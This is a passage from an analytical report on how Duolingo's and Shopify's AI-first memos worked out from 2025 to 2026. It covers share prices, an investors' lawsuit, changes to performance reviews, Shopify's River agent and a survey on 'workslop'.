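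Several other things changed at the same time, though. Duolingo improved its paid advertising, hired hundreds of online creators to promote the app, and ran promotions with two video games in the third quarter. The year-on-year comparison for the second quarter of 2026 was also easier, because the backlash had depressed the figures for the same quarter of 2025.

In June 2026 Duolingo held a one-time "Streak Revival", which let people restore their longest streak by completing three lessons. Duolingo says 15.4 million learners did so, nearly 8 million of whom had no active streak when it began. Someone who had abandoned a streak of hundreds of days in protest could have restored it within minutes. The company hasn't said, and may not know, how many of the returning learners had left over AI.

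### The share price

Duolingo's shares peaked near $540 in May 2025, after the memo and in the middle of the backlash, so investors were not alarmed at first. By 30 June the price was $410.02. Three sharp falls followed over the next eight months, each after a disclosure by the company. The figures are from Romero (2026), in *Pension fund accuses Duolingo of burying user-growth crisis*:

| Disclosure | What investors learned | Fall | Closing price |
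|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | User growth had slowed to 36%, and the company would put "teaching better" ahead of making more money from users | 25% | $193.74 |
| 12 January 2026 | The finance chief was resigning, and fourth-quarter user growth was about 30% | 8.5% | $161.74 |
| 26 February 2026 | The company expected user growth of only 20% in 2026, and bookings growth of 10 to 12% where analysts expected 20% | 14% | $101 |

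Investors were reacting to slower growth and to Duolingo's decision to accept lower profits for a while. None of these disclosures was about the memo, which could have contributed to the reaction only by helping to slow growth.

The three falls add up to about $98 a share, less than a quarter of the total drop from the peak. The price had already fallen to about $260 before the November announcement, even though revenue was still growing by 41 per cent. Fear of chatbots probably caused much of that earlier decline, because it concerns profits many years away and could lower the price while current results were good. The price in May was also so high that investors could easily be disappointed.

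The shares were at $98.57 at the end of March 2026 and $115.02 at the end of June. After the third-quarter results, they reached $174.12 during trading on 4 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo (DUOL) Surges 7.8% After Q3 2026 Earnings Hit EDGAR* (2026). That was only about a third of the peak.

### The investors' lawsuit

On 7 October 2026, a pension fund for police and firefighters in Dearborn Heights, Michigan, sued Duolingo, von Ahn and the former finance chief, Matthew Skaruppa. The fund filed the case as a class action in the federal court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, and seeks to represent other investors. The case covers 2 May 2025 to 26 February 2026. The fund is suing under the main US law against misleading investors and a related provision that can make executives liable for violations by a company they control.

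The fund's central allegation, Romero reports, is that the defendants hid how badly the push to make more money from users was hurting user growth. The fund says Duolingo flooded free users with ads they couldn't skip, and that the real purpose of Energy was to pressure them into paying. It also says the better a user did under Energy, the sooner the session ended. That conflicts with the company's description of Energy, in which correct answers earn units back, though good learners did lose the freedom they had under Hearts.

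Two of the allegations concern AI. The fund says Duolingo replaced human-written lessons with rushed, lower-quality AI content. It also says von Ahn wrongly blamed the slowdown on his memo alone and assured investors "that impact is in the past", when the real causes were friction and worse lessons.

Both sides have had reasons to slant their accounts. Blaming the memo was convenient for von Ahn in August 2025, because an apology and some milder posts could fix that problem, whereas friction was part of how the company made its money. The fund needs the memo to have mattered less, because investors already knew about the backlash and can hardly claim that Duolingo concealed it.

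The fund's argument about friction is much better supported than its argument about lessons. Von Ahn himself said in February 2026 that Duolingo had "found that the quickest way to increase monetization was basically by adding friction". But the fund must show that he knowingly or recklessly misled investors in August 2025, and what the company understood in February may not have been clear to it six months earlier. The fund says the A/B tests already showed the harm, while Duolingo told shareholders at the time that its test of Energy showed the opposite. The internal test results could matter a great deal if the case goes ahead. Duolingo does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

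## How both companies' AI rules changed in practice, 2025 to 2026

By December 2026 neither company had publicly withdrawn its memo. Duolingo had stopped judging employees by their use of AI, and Lütke had said that the answers to Shopify's review questions about AI use didn't matter. The other rules were still in place or were no longer mentioned publicly.

| Subject | Duolingo | Shopify |
|---|---|---|
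| Performance reviews | AI use no longer counts | Reviews asked about AI use, but Lütke says the answers "didn't matter" |
| Headcount | Staff grew in 2025; no word on whether the rule still applies | The company's president still defended the rule in February 2026 |
| Contractors | No public figures and no withdrawal | No rule |
| Choosing recruits | No public news | No rule |
| Ways of working | AI workshops and automated code review | An AI agent in the company chat writes code and prototypes |

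### Duolingo's performance reviews

Von Ahn disclosed the change on the *Silicon Valley Girl* podcast in early April 2026, nearly a year after the memo. *'I'm not going to force you'* (Munis, 2026) reports that some employees had begun to ask whether Duolingo wanted them to use AI for its own sake. Von Ahn said the company "backtracked" and told them that what mattered was doing their jobs as well as possible, with or without AI.

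Von Ahn explained the problem more fully in May on Bob Safian's podcast *Rapid Response*. In the Masters of Scale transcript, *Duolingo’s battle for learning in an AI world*, he recalls that many people told him they were using AI on a task only because he was going to evaluate them on it. Suppose a designer can draw an illustration by hand in two hours, or generate one in ten minutes and then spend three hours correcting it. If her reviewer counts AI use, she has a reason to use AI even though it takes longer.

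Such cases seem fairly common. WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, surveyed workers around the world and found that more than a third had skipped AI on some tasks because it would interrupt their work or take longer, according to Munis.

Duolingo employees who get more done with AI can still expect better reviews, because von Ahn wants to judge people on what they contribute and thinks AI helps most of them contribute more. He still maintained that the memo had caused no controversy inside the company. That is hard to reconcile with the many people who objected to the review rule, unless he meant that staff accepted AI in general.

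### Why good demonstrations can fail at scale

Von Ahn had also become more cautious about AI-written lessons. He told Safian that AI "demos really well", but that if Duolingo needed 1,000 stories to teach a language, perhaps 20 per cent would be "pure slop". The figure was an off-the-cuff illustration, not a measured error rate.

A demonstration usually consists of one story, often the best of several. Even a story picked at random would be good four times out of five, so anyone watching would probably be impressed. But the chance that ten random stories would all be good is only about 11 per cent. Among 1,000 stories, about 200 would be bad, and somebody has to read all 1,000 to find them. An editor who caught nine in ten of the bad ones would still miss about 20.

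Drafting with AI may still be worthwhile. If writing a story takes an hour and checking one takes ten minutes, writing 1,000 stories by hand takes 1,000 hours, while checking 1,000 AI drafts and rewriting the 200 bad ones takes about 367. Von Ahn's figure is therefore a strong reason to check AI stories before publishing them, but it does little to show that AI shouldn't draft them.

In his memo, von Ahn had been willing to accept occasional small drops in quality. He now said that Duolingo would not lower quality just to use AI, and that AI came nowhere near the creativity and polish of the company's best artists and designers. The pension fund suing Duolingo alleges that AI lessons lowered quality. Von Ahn's remarks don't settle the claim, because he didn't say how much low-quality AI content had reached learners.

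### AI in Duolingo's engineering

Duolingo meanwhile kept finding new uses for AI. In *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, a talk at the software conference QCon London, Deitke (2026) described how the company had partly automated its code review. Engineers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the product. Duolingo built a bot that assesses how risky each pull request is. The time to merge one fell from 18 to 12 hours, and defects did not increase. The company also ran workshops on using AI, so von Ahn seems to have kept his promise of training.

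Von Ahn told Safian that for a long time Duolingo's engineers were all using AI, yet the number of features the company released each month was not rising. This is compatible with faster merging. A change that waits six hours less reaches users sooner, but its author was probably working on something else during those hours anyway. Von Ahn said that AI handled some tasks amazingly well, but that when its code failed, finding out why could take up all the time engineers had saved. He thought this was slowly improving as coding agents got better.

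Von Ahn also described a "golden rule" for staff, that they should use AI to benefit learners, with cost savings welcome but secondary. Some of the benefits go only to subscribers. *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI* (Javed, 2026) quotes him as saying that learners must pay to practise conversation with AI because it costs Duolingo money.

### Duolingo's contractors and new hires

Von Ahn has never publicly withdrawn the plan to stop using contractors for work that AI can handle. Duolingo does not appear to have published how many contractors it had before the memo or how many it has now, so outsiders can't tell how far it carried out the plan. A spokesperson told Munis that AI tools don't "replace the people building Duolingo", which may or may not include contractors. If a fifth of AI-written stories are bad, Duolingo needs people to check them, but those people could be employees rather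 than contractors.

The headcount rule is almost as hard to trace. Von Ahn told Safian that Duolingo had still never laid anyone off and that its number of employees grew in 2025. He also wanted to hire more people because each could do more with AI. That reasoning works if the company has plenty of worthwhile work left, since an engineer who can build three features instead of two is then a better hire. But it seems to conflict with the memo, in which he told teams to automate more of their work before asking for anyone new. Duolingo could be doing both by approving many requests from teams that have tried AI first, so the growth in staff doesn't show that it dropped the rule.

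### Shopify's headcount

Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, was still defending the company's headcount rule in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises interviews from a technology talk show, he described the rule as hiring people only if AI can't do the job better. If the summary is accurate, this test is easier to meet than the one in the memo. Lütke had asked teams to show why they couldn't get the work done with AI, whereas Finkelstein's version would let a team hire someone for work that AI can do, but does badly.

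Shopify seems to have shrunk since the memo. It had 8,100 employees at the end of 2024, and in September 2026 Lütke said that 7,000 people were in its workplace chat (Farnam Street podcast transcript, *Tobi Lütke*). His figure is round and may include contractors, but it suggests a fall of about 14 per cent.

These numbers don't isolate the headcount rule's effect. Shopify's headcount was already falling before the rule existed, and the company had planned few new positions for 2025. For example, if 800 employees left in a year for ordinary reasons and Shopify hired 500, headcount would fall by 300 whether managers asked for 300 more people and failed to show that AI couldn't do the work, asked and met a budget limit, or never asked. Measuring the rule's effect would require knowing how many requests managers made and how many Shopify refused only because of AI, and the company does not appear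 to have published either number. Duolingo's staff grew under a similar rule, which is another reason not to infer much from the direction of the change.

In a May 2026 interview with the investor Jack Altman, Lütke bet on teams of three to five people, according to Podcast Digest's *Tobi Lütke*. He argued that AI could now give every team good summaries of what customers were saying and made everyone fairly competent at every skill. Smaller teams need not mean fewer employees, since 7,000 people could form 1,750 teams of four. He also warned that companies can't spend 70 per cent of their revenue on AI "forever". A manager who uses AI instead of hiring saves a salary but adds to the AI bill, and the memo didn't explain how to compare the two costs.

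### River

The biggest change in how Shopify's staff work is probably River, an AI agent in the company's Slack. Employees can ask it to answer a question, summarise a discussion, research a topic or change the code. It can also build a prototype in about an hour, which makes the memo's rule about prototypes easy to follow. Lütke told Shane Parrish, host of the podcast *The Knowledge Project*, that "probably up to about 50%" of Shopify's pull requests now came from Slack conversations.

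That doesn't mean River does half the programming, because a pull request that corrects a spelling mistake counts the same as one that rebuilds the checkout. Lütke was also counting proposed changes, some of which reviewers presumably reject. But he also said very few people at Shopify still wrote code directly, and those who did had many agents helping them.

During quiet hours, River reviews the day's conversations and writes notes on what went wrong, and Shopify loads those notes into later sessions. Tasks that are hard for River also show engineers where their own tools are poor. Lütke gave the example of choosing which tests to run after a small change, which could take River 30 minutes at the end of a task. Shopify trained a separate model to predict the right tests, and Lütke said such fixes also make the systems easier for people to use.

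River works only in public channels, where anyone at the company can watch. *Learning on the Shop floor* (Willison, 2026) quotes Lütke's account of his own channel, where more than 100 people comment, help with reviews and "learn from watching". Lütke likens this to a *Lehrwerkstatt*, a German training workshop for apprentices. Learning this way partly addresses Forrester's doubts about self-directed learning and Kent Beck's point that new techniques spread through personal ties. Watching a colleague use AI is much closer to what Beck had in mind than answering a question in a performance review.

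Lütke follows his own rule when he makes hard decisions. He has several agents, running on different companies' models, analyze the question separately, and then another model combines their answers. This takes half an hour and costs $15 to $20, and he thinks the same work would take him a month by hand.

### Slop grenades

When Parrish asked whether AI had made anything worse, Lütke said that lazy work now shows up as too much output instead of too little. Shopify's staff call the results "slop grenades". For example, an employee tells an agent to change some code and approves the result without really reading it, so colleagues have to notice that it looks wrong. Or someone has AI expand a simple point into a long email, which the recipient then has AI shorten.

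The sender saves time by leaving the reviewer with more work. If an engineer spends two minutes asking AI for a change and a colleague spends 40 minutes finding out why it is wrong, Shopify has lost 42 minutes, but the engineer appears to have produced more. The same mistake can affect how the headcount rule is applied, because a team can easily seem to manage with AI if nobody counts the hours other teams spend checking the team's work.

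Lütke still valued the use of AI, but he objected to people sending colleagues work that nobody had read. In the interview covered in *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he called "this reflexive reaching for AI", and using it well, one of the most important skills for people to build. Osmonbekov overstated the change by counting him among technology leaders who were "changing their tune", though Lütke had moved closer to Forrester, which had wanted employees to be judicious from the start.

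### Shopify's review questions

The following month, the trade press reported Lütke's account of the AI questions in performance reviews. *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) quotes him as saying that peer ratings on AI use "didn't matter". According to Southern's summary, one reason to ask anyway is that the question can give a company a reputation to live up to. *Tobi Lütke* (Dobler, 2026), published on the German trade site Dr. Web, also reports that the question never counted.

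Employees who filled in the form in 2025 had no obvious way of knowing this. If they believed the answers counted, they could have felt as much pressure to use AI as if it were a real criterion, even on tasks where it didn't help. Duolingo's staff had complained about that kind of pressure. Now that Lütke has publicly played down the answers, Shopify's employees presumably feel less of it. In any case, an employee who achieved more by using AI could have earned a better review for the results.

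### The workslop survey

Researchers use the word workslop for AI-made work that looks finished but leaves colleagues to check and repair it. In 2026, BetterUp Labs, part of a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 962 full-time US desk workers. Osmonbekov reports that 52.7 per cent admitted sending workslop to colleagues and 38 per cent had received it. Recipients estimated that they spent an average of 3.4 hours a month repairing it, and 36 per cent of them wanted to avoid working with the sender.

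In a 160-hour working month, 3.4 hours is about 2 per cent. The average across all workers, including those who reported receiving no workslop, is about 1.3 hours. AI would not have to save people much time to make up for that. But these are people's own estimates, and they cover only the workslop that recipients noticed. Since more people sent it than reported receiving it, either some went unnoticed or much of it went to a smaller group, such as managers and code reviewers.

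People whose employers encouraged AI use were more likely to send workslop. That may be because pressure from memos like Lütke's makes people careless, or just because they use AI more. If one in ten AI-made documents is workslop, someone who makes 20 a month sends two and someone who makes ten sends one, though both are equally careful. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in finding problems at work that coaching might solve.

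Osmonbekov describes the 3.4 hours as an increase from two hours in the 2025 survey, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 2025 cost estimate was $186 a month per employee, or $93 an hour if the two hours were a monthly total. That is a very high wage for an average desk worker, so the two hours probably referred to each piece of workslop. The share of workers who received any workslop barely changed, from 40 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2026.

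### Other employers

Meta's employees ran a leaderboard of the 250 colleagues who used the most AI tokens, the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure use. The leaderboard was gone by April 2026, according to Munis. Such a ranking rewards only volume, so an employee could climb it by having an agent rewrite the same report fifty times.

Omnisend, a marketing software company, took the opposite approach to Duolingo that month and began offering raises of 2 to 4 per cent to outstanding users of AI. It judges employees on the time and money they save, the concrete results of their AI work and how widely colleagues adopt their methods. The raise therefore excludes employees who use AI for its own sake, as well as those who get equally good results without it.
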